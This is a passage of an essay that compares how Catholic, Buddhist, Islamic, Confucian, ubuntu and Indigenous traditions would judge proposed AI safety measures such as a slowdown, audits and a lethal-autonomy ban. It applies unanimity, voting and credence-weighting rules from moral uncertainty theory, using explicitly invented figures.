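Some of the disagreement is about facts. Belief in providence hardly changes the verdicts, since it doesn't rule out billions of deaths. Belief in rebirth matters more, because it affects whether a Buddhist judging a slowdown counts the loss of future human births. Beliefs about souls and consciousness matter most, for example in judgments of AI welfare protections.

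Suppose a rule forbids a company to run a stressful test on a million copies of a model when a hundred would reveal as much. A Catholic might object to the rule because she believes that the copies feel nothing and that the rule encourages people to mistake machines for persons. If a discovery convinced her that the copies do feel pain, but changed none of her other beliefs, she would still think that they have no immortal soul, are not persons and do not bear God's image. But she should then support the rule, because her Church already teaches that people should not make animals suffer needlessly, and the company would be making 999,900 copies suffer for no purpose.

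Now suppose that a Buddhist who supported the rule becomes convinced that no stream of consciousness could enter a computer. He still cares about every sentient being, but he no longer thinks the copies are among them. In his view, the rule would protect nobody, and he would be left with Thupten Jinpa's warning against attributing sentience to machines. He should probably oppose the rule, which means the two have switched positions without changing any of their moral beliefs.

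This disagreement is factual, but it may not be settled soon because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Even if it were settled, the traditions would still disagree about what gives a being moral standing. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei think a robot could be a person without being sentient, as long as it relates to people in the right way. Kite thinks people should respect machines whether or not the machines feel anything.

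Third, the traditions disagree about why extinction is bad. This matters most for the slowdown, where the deaths on each side may be nearly equal. On Metz's principle, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to people alive now and their relationships, so enough deaths from delayed cures could outweigh a small reduction in the risk of extinction. A Confucian also counts every ancestor left without descendants, and a Haudenosaunee leader counts a nation that would cease to exist, so both can accept more deaths from a slowdown than Metz can.

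The traditions also differ in which means they forbid, though this is easy to miss because nearly all of them object to the single secured project. Suppose a rival laboratory is days away from releasing a system that will kill everyone, and the project can stop it only by killing an innocent engineer, the one person who knows the release code. A Thomist has to refuse, because the engineer's death would be the means of stopping the release. The doctrine of double effect might permit bombing the laboratory's computers even if a cleaner died, but only because that death would be a side effect.

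Al-Ghazali discussed an enemy army that advances behind a shield of Muslim captives. He allowed the defenders to shoot, but only if the danger was certain, put something essential at risk and affected the whole community. A Thomist might agree, since the defenders are aiming at the army. Al-Ghazali did not allow people in a sinking boat to throw one passenger overboard to save the rest. One of his reasons was that the people in the boat are not the whole community.

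Extinction would threaten everyone, so a jurist might extend his reasoning to the engineer. The exception would rarely apply, because hardly any forecast about AI is certain. But the Thomist has no such exception, so the agreement against the project could break down in exactly the emergency its supporters have in mind.

### Agreement on a word

Religious leaders who discuss AI usually look for agreement on words such as dignity and responsibility. Ecumenical News reports that Dietrich Werner, president of the ethics network Globethics, thinks Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu and secular humanist traditions all have something to offer on human dignity. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, a Hindu opinion piece from ABP Live, proposes a permanent interfaith alliance on AI. Its members would not need to share a theology, because every faith can affirm compassion, responsibility, humility and reverence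 for life.

The traditions can probably agree on the importance of dignity, but it is hard to tell what anyone would do differently as a result. For a Catholic, human dignity comes from being made in God's image, and rules that treat machines as possible victims threaten it. Pak-Hang Wong thinks robots might earn personhood by taking on ethical roles, so his idea of dignity could give people a reason to protect some of them. Wong and a Catholic could therefore support the same declaration on dignity but disagree about a bill on AI welfare.

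The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this problem in the 1990s. People often agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, everyone condemns murder, but not everyone thinks abortion is murder. He called such agreements incompletely specified. He was more interested in the opposite case, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest rule, without agreeing on a deeper theory. One person may want to protect an endangered species because people have duties to nature, and another because the species might yield a medicine.

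The traditions agree on dignity in the first way and on audits in the second. The agreement on audits is much more useful to someone drafting a law.

### Maritain and the Declaration of 1948

People who hope for agreement across traditions often cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain told the best-known story about it. Angelus News quotes the version in his 1951 book *Man and the State*, in which someone is astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies have agreed on a list of rights. The champions reply that they agree "provided we are not asked why".

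The story has changed in the retelling. The philosopher V. Bradley Lewis attributes the answer to Maritain himself, and Angelus News places the scene at a drafting session for the Declaration. In the book, the speakers are unnamed people at a meeting of UNESCO's French national commission, who were not drafting the Declaration. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's formal part in the drafting as brief.

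In the spring of 1947, UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires on the philosophical basis of human rights to find out whether the world's traditions agreed. It got about sixty replies, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). A committee that included the Confucian philosopher Lo Chung-Shu wrote a report for the UN commission responsible for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most of the commission's members had never heard of the survey, and in December the commission voted 8 to 4 not to pass the report on to governments.

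Decades later, some scholars cited the survey as proof that every culture already accepted human rights. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, thinks this is implausible. Later accounts relied heavily on UNESCO's 1949 volume, which contained 30 of the replies and suggested more agreement than there was. Goodale found 22 more replies in the archives, along with letters from people who refused to take part because they objected to the whole idea. The American Anthropological Association's *1947 Statement on Human Rights*, which began as a reply to the survey, argued that respect for cultures matters as much as respect for individuals.

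The drafting is better evidence for Maritain's idea. Brazil wanted the first article to say that people are made in the image and likeness of God. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that the Declaration was also for people who did not share that belief, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. The drafters also removed the words "by nature", which would have committed everyone to a theory of natural rights. Chang had wanted the article to mention the Confucian idea of *ren* alongside reason. The English text uses "conscience", which loses most of what he meant.

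This is roughly what Maritain recommended. He thought his own justification of human rights was the only true one, but he did not require anyone else to accept it. The American philosopher Richard McKeon, who helped write the UNESCO report, made a similar point in UNESCO's 1949 volume *Human Rights*. He argued that solving practical problems involves philosophical commitments, but that people can agree on what to do without sharing them.

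The Declaration passed in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because the text gave people a right to change their religion, while Pakistan's foreign minister quoted the Qur'an in support of that right. States that agreed on the text still disagreed about what to do about it. When states turned the Declaration into binding law, they split it into two treaties. The United States has never ratified the one on economic and social rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still colonies in 1948 and had no vote. *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* counts decolonisation and the new states it created among the most important changes since then.

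Leaving the reasons out of an AI agreement works best when the text specifies exactly what people must do. A treaty needs no theory of dignity to forbid a machine to fire without a named officer's approval, but if it only required respect for dignity, each government would have to supply its own theory.

### Would they still agree if they were stronger?

The American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons from their own beliefs. This requires more than agreement on a text. He contrasted it with a modus vivendi, a truce that holds only while neither side can win. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, either side might have stopped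 once it became strong enough.

Rawls's test is whether people would keep supporting an arrangement if their own side gained power. He designed it for the citizens of one democracy, but it also distinguishes the agreements in the table that would survive such a change from those that would not. Support for audits seems to pass, because the Buddhist reason for outside criticism is that people judge their own conduct badly, which is at least as true of powerful people.

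Some of the opposition to the single secured project depends on who would run it. Pope Leo would object to a superintelligence that surpassed humanity even if the Vatican ran the project. But a Muslim who objects because most Muslims would have no say might feel differently about a project run from Riyadh, and a Confucian could support one whose leaders were virtuous. Support for the lethal-decision ban is also partly conditional, since some governments would give up autonomous weapons only as long as their rivals did.

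ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, are more optimistic than Rawls's test would suggest. Drawing on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan, they argue that mistrust between East and West is due more to misunderstanding, and less to fundamental disagreement, than people suppose. They also argue that countries can agree on practical matters without agreeing on abstract values, and don't need common rules for everything. Military AI needs an international agreement, because each country might gain by building weapons that make everyone less safe. In healthcare, cultures may weigh costs and benefits differently, so regional rules may be better.

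The table mostly supports ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues on practical agreement. It gives less support to the idea that misunderstanding is the main problem, at least for AI welfare protections. A Catholic and a Buddhist could understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether an AI system is conscious. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also covered only Europe, North America and East Asia, and they left for later work the unequal power between countries that lead in AI and countries that import it. That inequality puts the most strain on agreement about a slowdown.

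### A slowdown that poor countries pay for

In the earlier example, a slowdown cuts the risk of extinction this century from 20% to 18%, but 200 million people die of diseases that faster AI would have cured. Suppose 180 million of them live in poor countries with a combined population of one billion, and the other 20 million live among the remaining seven billion people. All these numbers are invented.

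In the poor countries, the treaty saves 20 million expected lives (2% of a billion) by lowering the risk of extinction, but loses 180 million through the delay. In the rest of the world, it saves 140 million and loses 20 million. The treaty therefore greatly benefits most of the world but is disastrous for the people with the least influence over it.

None of the three unconditional approvals would remain unconditional in this version of the case. Zhao counts a change as good only if everyone gains from it, and here a billion people lose, so he should reject the treaty as it stands. A Thomist might still think that humanity must not endanger itself. But Catholic social teaching gives special priority to the needs of the poor, so a Thomist would hardly let rich countries make themselves safer if other people died as a result. A traditional Buddhist could accept the treaty for the sake of future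 human births, but would want it to help the sick, because the Buddha told his monks that anyone who would look after him should look after the sick.

The conditional approvals become harder to obtain. AbuTaleb and colleagues rank definite harms above speculative ones, and here the deaths from disease are the definite harm. Ubuntu's practice of consensus would include the poor countries, which would presumably refuse. Indigenous nations that asked for a right of consent could hardly deny that right to others.

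Some of these countries already contribute to AI without gaining much from it. Ahmed reports in *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI* that the theologian Léocadie Lushombo said at the launch of the encyclical that minerals for AI hardware often come from extractive mining in the Global South, which can give the technology a colonial character. A treaty that delayed these countries' medicines would add to their burden.

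All six traditions could probably support a different treaty, one that exempts medical AI, gives poor countries a vote on its terms, and obliges rich countries to pay for healthcare in the meantime. Much of that healthcare wouldn't need AI. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although bed nets and drugs against it are cheap. For poor countries to break even, the exemption and payments together would have to prevent 160 million of the 180 million deaths.

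Whether that is achievable depends partly on whether narrow systems that only design drugs can find most of the cures. If they can, the exemption reduces safety only a little. If the cures require the most capable general models, exempting medicine would exempt the systems the treaty is meant to restrain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' distinction between global rules for weapons and regional rules for healthcare would then be little help, because the same model could fall into both categories.

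Suppose the exemption and the payments prevented only half of the deaths. The poor countries would still lose 90 million people to save 20 million. Zhao's standard and ubuntu's demand for consensus would count against the treaty. A traditional Buddhist could still support it for the sake of future births, and a Thomist because humanity must not gamble with its own existence. Followers of the different traditions would now have to ask one another for their reasons, because they would be deciding whether people who gain nothing from the treaty should die for it.

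## Whether adding traditions enlarges or shrinks the robust set

A government will probably get a different list of robust AI safety measures if it consults a bishop, a mufti and a Cree language keeper as well as two utilitarians. Whether that list is longer depends largely on how the government handles disagreement among them. If everyone consulted has to approve each measure, consulting more people can never lengthen the list.

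### Why unanimity can only shrink the set

For a fixed list of measures, let *R* be the current robust set, meaning the measures that every view consulted so far approves of. Let *A* be the measures that a newly added view approves of. The new robust set consists of the measures that both the earlier views and the new one approve of, which is the overlap *R* ∩ *A*. Everything in the overlap is also in *R*, so adding a view either shrinks the robust set or leaves it unchanged.

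The proof works for any new view, whether a seventh religious tradition or another kind of utilitarianism. It also works for the weaker test, which requires only that no view objects, if we replace "approves of" with "doesn't object to".

Both tests give every view a veto. The Gaia Liberation Front, which wants to exterminate humanity, would presumably object to any measure that made human extinction less likely, so including it would leave the robust set almost empty. Someone has to choose which views to consult, and that choice can determine the result before anyone examines the measures.

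The same arithmetic applies to states, though a state is not a moral view. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that any one of the 128 member states could block a proposal at the November talks on autonomous weapons, while nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly. If those countries all belong to the forum, they would have had the 86 votes that a two-thirds rule would require. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month before the talks.

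### Three views, then six

Suppose three views judge the six measures, and three more views join them later. The numbers of approvals are invented.

| Measure | First three views | Added three views | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Negotiated slowdown | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Outside audits with liability | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Lethal-decision ban | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI welfare protections | 1 | 1 | 2 |
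| Single secured project | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a measure must be supported by every view to count as robust, the robust set initially contains alignment research, the slowdown and audits. One of the added views doesn't support alignment research, so only the slowdown and audits remain.

If two thirds of the views must approve, the set starts with the same three measures but grows to four. Alignment research stays in the set with five approvals out of six, and the lethal-decision ban joins it with four, the minimum required.

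Under this rule, a measure's overall support is an average of its support in the old group and in the new one, so a measure that passes or fails in both groups does the same overall. Only a measure that passes in one group and fails in the other can enter or leave the set. If *k* new views all approve of the ban, its support is (1 + *k*)/(3 + *k*), which first reaches two thirds when *k* is three. The ban would have stayed out if one of the three new views had not approved of it.

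Counting how many traditions support an intervention also depends on whether different versions of a tradition are counted separately. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord describe a similar problem for people who follow the moral theory they find most likely. In their example, Sophie has a credence, or degree of belief, of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory, so she follows utilitarianism. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she gives each of them 30%. The rival is now the theory she finds most likely, although her credence in it is still 40%.

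In the invented example, four of the six views support the ban. If one of the other two turns out to be two schools that both reject the ban, support drops to four out of seven and the ban fails. If one of the supporting views splits into two supporting schools instead, support rises to five out of seven and the ban passes. This is a serious problem for any vote among traditions, because several thousand Indigenous peoples could each claim a vote, and so could Sunni and Shi'i Muslims. Requiring unanimity avoids the problem, since two schools that agree have no more power than one.

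### First supporters, new measures and redesigns

A robust set can also grow without a two-thirds rule. For example, if a measure qualifies when at least one view approves and none objects, a new view can add an unopposed measure by being the first to support it. Islamic ethics is silent on AI welfare protections, so they would not qualify if it were the only view consulted. Adding the Buddhist view, which conditionally approves of them, would bring them into the set. Then adding the Catholic view, which objects to them, would remove them.

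MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a principle that supports this test. If some of the theories a person finds credible favour an option and all the others rank it equal to the alternative, the person should choose it. But silence isn't the same as ranking two options equally. A jurist who has never considered AI welfare might object to the protections once he has, so it would be wise to ask him before counting his silence as consent.

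The proof assumed a fixed list of measures, but a new view can also propose a new one. One example is community control over data, which comes from Māori practice, though every other view would still have to approve it. The Straits Times reports that Pope Leo doesn't want private companies alone to own AI data. That is encouraging but not quite the same as community control, because a state could take over a people's recordings and satisfy the pope without giving that people any control.

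Redesigning a measure is probably the most useful way to enlarge the set. Suppose the one view against alignment research opposes it because a few engineers would choose the values. If the research included a public debate over those values, that view might support it, and the unanimous set would have three measures again. But the redesigned measure is in effect a new one, so it has to be checked against the other five views. A view that supported the research because it was quick might oppose the slower version.

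*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that helps explain why even a religious developer might want such a debate. Some fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligent AI imagine that an atheist had finished it first. They would presumably not want the atheist to build his convictions into it. If so, they need a reason for building in theirs that he couldn't also give for building in his.

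Existing efforts fall short of a public debate. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities (2026), which organised the New York roundtable between AI companies and religious groups, describes it as a closed-door discussion among invited participants. Avvenire's *Un patto tra le fedi per algoritmi “umani”* (2026) reports that a second meeting, in Paris in June, aimed at a binding pact between the faiths and the other parties. Such a pact could restrain companies more than a discussion does, but believers who didn't attend would still have had no say in it.

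A debate also needs a way to reach a decision. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists several standards that a model's values might follow, including average opinion, expert opinion and what would best protect vulnerable people. It treats people's preferences as evidence about the right values, not as the final standard, and warns that alignment could reduce moral pluralism. Average opinion would be a particularly bad standard for small traditions, because 1.4 billion Catholics would outweigh all Lakota and Māori people combined.

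The traditions may not need to agree on one set of values, though. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes polycentric governance, in which several centres make decisions and each community keeps authority over the systems that affect it. A Muslim community could then have an AI religious adviser trained on its own sources, and a Buddhist community could have something quite different. This wouldn't work for a system that could kill people outside the community that runs it.

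Combining measures sometimes helps too. Suppose two measures score +6 and −2 under one view, and −2 and +6 under another. Neither measure passes alone, but the package scores +4 under both views. This works only if the views allow trade-offs. A Thomist who thinks that a measure requires killing an innocent person will reject any package that contains it.

Combining proposals in one package can also lose support. According to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration*, the *Rome Declaration* (2026) by members of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly calls for both a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI and work towards eliminating nuclear arms. The Russian Orthodox Church, which blesses nuclear weapons, might support the first request but could hardly sign a text that includes both.

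Collecting signatures can make agreement look easier than it is. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has an unusually broad coalition of endorsers, including the Congress of Christian Leaders, an American teachers' union and Progressive Democrats of America. But people who disagree with a petition don't sign it, so every new name makes the support look wider. Testing robustness requires choosing which views to include before knowing what they imply.

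### Weighting views by credence

Vetoes and votes don't account for how likely a moral view is to be correct or how much is at stake according to it. *Moral Uncertainty* recommends accounting for both by choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each.

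One of the book's examples shows why this can give better results than a vote. Susan has medicine for a human and a chimpanzee, and she is evenly divided on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving all the medicine to either patient would be right on one theory and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it would be slightly wrong on both, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think she should split it. Many compromises between religious traditions would also have to be options that aren't best by any tradition's standards.

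Adding a tradition can change the result in either direction. Suppose the views that a minister already takes seriously give a measure an average score of +4, with doing nothing at 0. She then comes to have a credence of 0.3 in a tradition that scores it at −20. Her other views share the remaining 0.7, so the new average is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−20) = 2.8 − 6 = −3.2,

and the measure drops out of her robust set. Another measure starts at −1, and she gives a credence of 0.2 to a tradition that scores it at +10. The new average is

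0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = −0.8 + 2 = +1.2,

so this measure gets in.

This method also avoids Sophie's problem, because when a tradition splits into two schools, the two schools share its credence. If both give the same score the tradition did, the average doesn't change.

The main difficulty is comparing the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers someone who can save five people by killing one and is evenly divided between utilitarianism and a theory that forbids the killing. The killing has the higher average only if breaking the prohibition is less bad than four extra deaths, and neither theory settles whether it is. In the minister's first case, if one point on the tradition's scale is worth only a tenth of a point on hers, the −20 becomes −2 and the average becomes +2.2.

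Philosophers have proposed several ways to put theories on one scale. One way is to use values the theories share. For example, a theory that values only welfare and one that values both welfare and beauty might agree on what a unit of welfare is worth. This is little help with traditions that share no such unit. Another way is to assume that all theories already use the same universal scale, but it is unclear whether they do.

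Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size for every theory. Suppose the minister's earlier scores run from −5 to +5 and the tradition's from −20 to +20. Shrinking the tradition's scale to match turns −20 into −5, and the average becomes 2.8 − 1.5 = +1.3. Now suppose someone removes the tradition's highest-scoring measure, and the next-highest score is 0. The tradition's scores now cover 20 points rather than 40, so −20 becomes −10 and the average falls to −0.2. The first measure has dropped out because an unrelated one is no longer available, which is hard to defend.

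MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt later proposed equalising how widely each theory's scores vary over all possible options. This keeps the list of available measures from affecting the scale, but someone has to decide how much each of infinitely many possible options counts.

Some traditions don't give scores. The five classes of Islamic law rank actions from obligatory to forbidden, without specifying how much worse a forbidden action is than a disliked one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adapting voting methods for theories that only rank options. A person could give each tradition votes in proportion to her credence in it. This would also avoid counting every tradition equally, but she would lose most of the information about the stakes.

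Religious stakes can also be infinite. If a tradition teaches that a measure will lead souls to eternal damnation, the measure might be scored at minus infinity, and any credence above zero in that tradition would then rule it out. If another tradition promised infinite good from the same measure, the average would be undefined. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins traces such swamping to how people assign the scores. He suggests asking how much one would want an option, supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. That might keep the numbers finite, but someone who imagines that hell is real may want to avoid it more than anything else.

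*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that if someone trusts different traditions on different subjects, so that credences vary with context, the weighted average can violate weak Pareto, the very mild condition that an option every view prefers should win. Suppose, with invented scores, that the lethal-decision ban scores 10 and audits score 9 on a Catholic view, while the ban scores 2 and audits score 1 on a Buddhist view. Someone who gives the Buddhist view 80% of the weight on weapons and the Catholic view 80% on corporate responsibility gets 3.6 for the ban and 7.4 for audits, so she ranks audits first even though both views favor the ban.

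Even with a common scale, credence weighting is a better guide for one person than for a treaty. A devout Muslim and a devout Catholic have very different credences, so they have different robust sets. Van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that the method is unsuitable for deciding which risks people may impose on others, because theories can't be compared in the way it requires and the result can't be justified to those affected. The second reason seems decisive for public decisions, since a government can hardly tell people that their treatment is acceptable because its minister gave their religion a credence of 0.05.

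### The rules applied to the six traditions

For the weighted average, each of the six traditions gets a credence of one sixth, and approval scores +2, conditional approval +1 and an objection −2. These numbers are only illustrative. Indigenous writers disagree about AI welfare protections, so their verdict counts as half an approval in a vote and as 0 in the average. If silence is treated as neutral, a silent tradition doesn't count in a vote and scores 0 in the average. If silence is treated as refusal, it counts as an objection.

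"The main four" are alignment research, the negotiated slowdown, the lethal-decision ban and outside audits with liability.

| Rule | Silence as neutral | Silence as refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All approve, conditions allowed | The main four | The main four |
| All approve without conditions | Audits | Audits |
| Two thirds approve, conditions allowed | The main four and AI welfare protections | The main four |
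| No view objects | The main four | The main four |
| Weighted average above 0 | The main four and AI welfare protections | The main four |

The main four pass every rule that allows conditions, and the single secured project fails every rule. How silence is counted affects only AI welfare protections, because Islamic ethics is silent on them and no tradition is silent on anything else. If silence is neutral, the protections get 3.5 approvals out of five (70%), which passes the two-thirds vote, and average about +0.17. If silence is a refusal, they get 3.5 out of six (58%), which fails the vote, and average about −0.17. This result is very fragile, because the protections would fail the vote in both cases if the divided Indigenous verdict counted as a refusal, and pass in both if it counted as a full approval.

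Someone with a credence of one half in Catholic teaching and one tenth in each other tradition would also reach a different answer. With those credences and the same scores, AI welfare protections would average −0.7, even if a tradition's silence counts as neutral.

Whether adding traditions shrinks the unanimous set depends on which tradition comes first, but the final set is the same main four measures in any order. The Catholic view is favorable to those four and opposed to the other two, so adding the remaining five traditions to it removes nothing. The Buddhist view is at least conditionally favorable to all six, so if it comes first, adding the Catholic view next removes two measures and adding the rest removes none.

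A secular starting list could shrink in much the same way. A total utilitarian would approve of the single secured project if they thought it more likely to prevent extinction than to produce tyranny, but nearly all the traditions would rule it out.

Unanimity is also very sensitive to mistakes about what a tradition implies, and most of the verdicts are inferences. Suppose each recorded approval has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A measure with six recorded approvals then has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of truly having all six, and about a 98% chance of having at least four. A claim of unanimous support therefore requires much better evidence than a claim of broad support.

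### Whether a smaller set is a loss

If a measure drops out when a tradition is added, the tradition's followers already objected to it, and the earlier list looked robust only because nobody had asked them. Learning of the objection early is useful to someone drafting a treaty, since a government may raise it later, when there is less time to respond. For someone trying to find out what is right, its value depends on how credible the new view is. The Gaia Liberation Front's objection to a slowdown shows what its members want, but it gives hardly anyone a reason to doubt the slowdown.

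The loss comes when people treat a failed test as a reason to do nothing, because doing nothing would fail the same test. Pope Leo wants AI to develop more slowly, Zhao Tingyang wants a ban on some kinds of it, and the Indigenous working group wants developers to answer to communities. None of them would approve of carrying on as usual. If the robust set were empty, every available option would face an objection, so people would have to compare the objections. A rule that keeps the status quo by default favours whoever benefits from the status quo.

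It also matters how permanent the disagreements are. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) says that much thinking about AI alignment assumes what it calls the axiom of rational convergence, roughly that sufficiently rational people would come to agree about morality. If so, a measure that drops out of the robust set may return after more thought, and delay may be worthwhile. The paper rejects the axiom and borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. On this view, people should spend less effort looking for values that everyone will eventually share and more on finding arrangements that different communities can live with.

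The six traditions partly support the quilt. Some of their disagreements are factual, and a discovery about machine consciousness could bring a Catholic and a Buddhist closer together. But disagreements about God and rebirth have lasted two thousand years and are unlikely to end before anyone builds a superintelligence.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* suggests that goals such as preventing AI from killing everyone only appear to be morally thin, and in fact depend on richer and more disputed values. This is true of preventing extinction in general, since the traditions disagree about gentle, voluntary extinction and about AI successors. It is much less convincing about killing, because all six traditions, the secular equivalence theorists and nearly all pro-extinctionists would condemn a machine that killed everyone. They disagree about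 what to sacrifice to prevent it, however, so their agreement on the goal does not settle which interventions they would support.

### When conditions weaken a measure

Only audits have unanimous approval without conditions, so the other three main measures depend on whether a workable version can meet everyone's demands. Six conditional approvals don't guarantee that such a version exists. Suppose a measure comes in three versions. One view accepts the first and second, another accepts the second and third, and another accepts the first and third. Any two views can agree on a version, but all three can't. The intersection proof also applies to versions of a single measure, so each new condition can shrink the set of acceptable versions but can't enlarge it.

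The conditions on a slowdown seem mostly compatible, because a single treaty can exempt medical research and small community projects and also give poor countries a vote. The conditions on alignment research conflict more, at least when the goal is to give every model the same values.

Even compatible conditions can weaken a measure. The slowdown in the earlier example averts 160 million expected deaths but causes 200 million by delaying cures. Suppose the treaty gains four conditions, each of which removes a fifth of its remaining effect on the risk. It then keeps 0.8^4, or about 41%, of that effect and averts about 66 million expected deaths. If an exemption for medicine also reduces the deaths from delay to 20 million, the equivalence theorist who rejected the original treaty should accept this one, because it is better overall for people now alive even though it reduces the risk of extinction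 less.

Some conditions would do far more damage. If any laboratory could escape the treaty by calling its most capable model a medical tool, the treaty might have no effect on the risk and still delay some cures with its paperwork. Negotiators should therefore be fairly generous about who pays, who votes and when the treaty expires, but very strict about which systems it exempts.

The Geneva talks show another way to weaken a measure. A News reports that before the November conference, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules without deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. Leaving that question open made agreement possible, but it is the most important question about the rules. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

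InfoCom also reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider a process, outside the existing forum, in which no single state could block the text. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a good precedent. After the same forum agreed only on weak rules for landmines in 1996, a group of states negotiated the full ban elsewhere the following year. Most of the world's states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

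A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would still restrain its members and might make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. A slowdown suits this approach much less, because a country that stayed out could use the delay to catch up or pull ahead. Without the United States or China, a strict treaty that all six traditions approved might only change who builds a superintelligence first.
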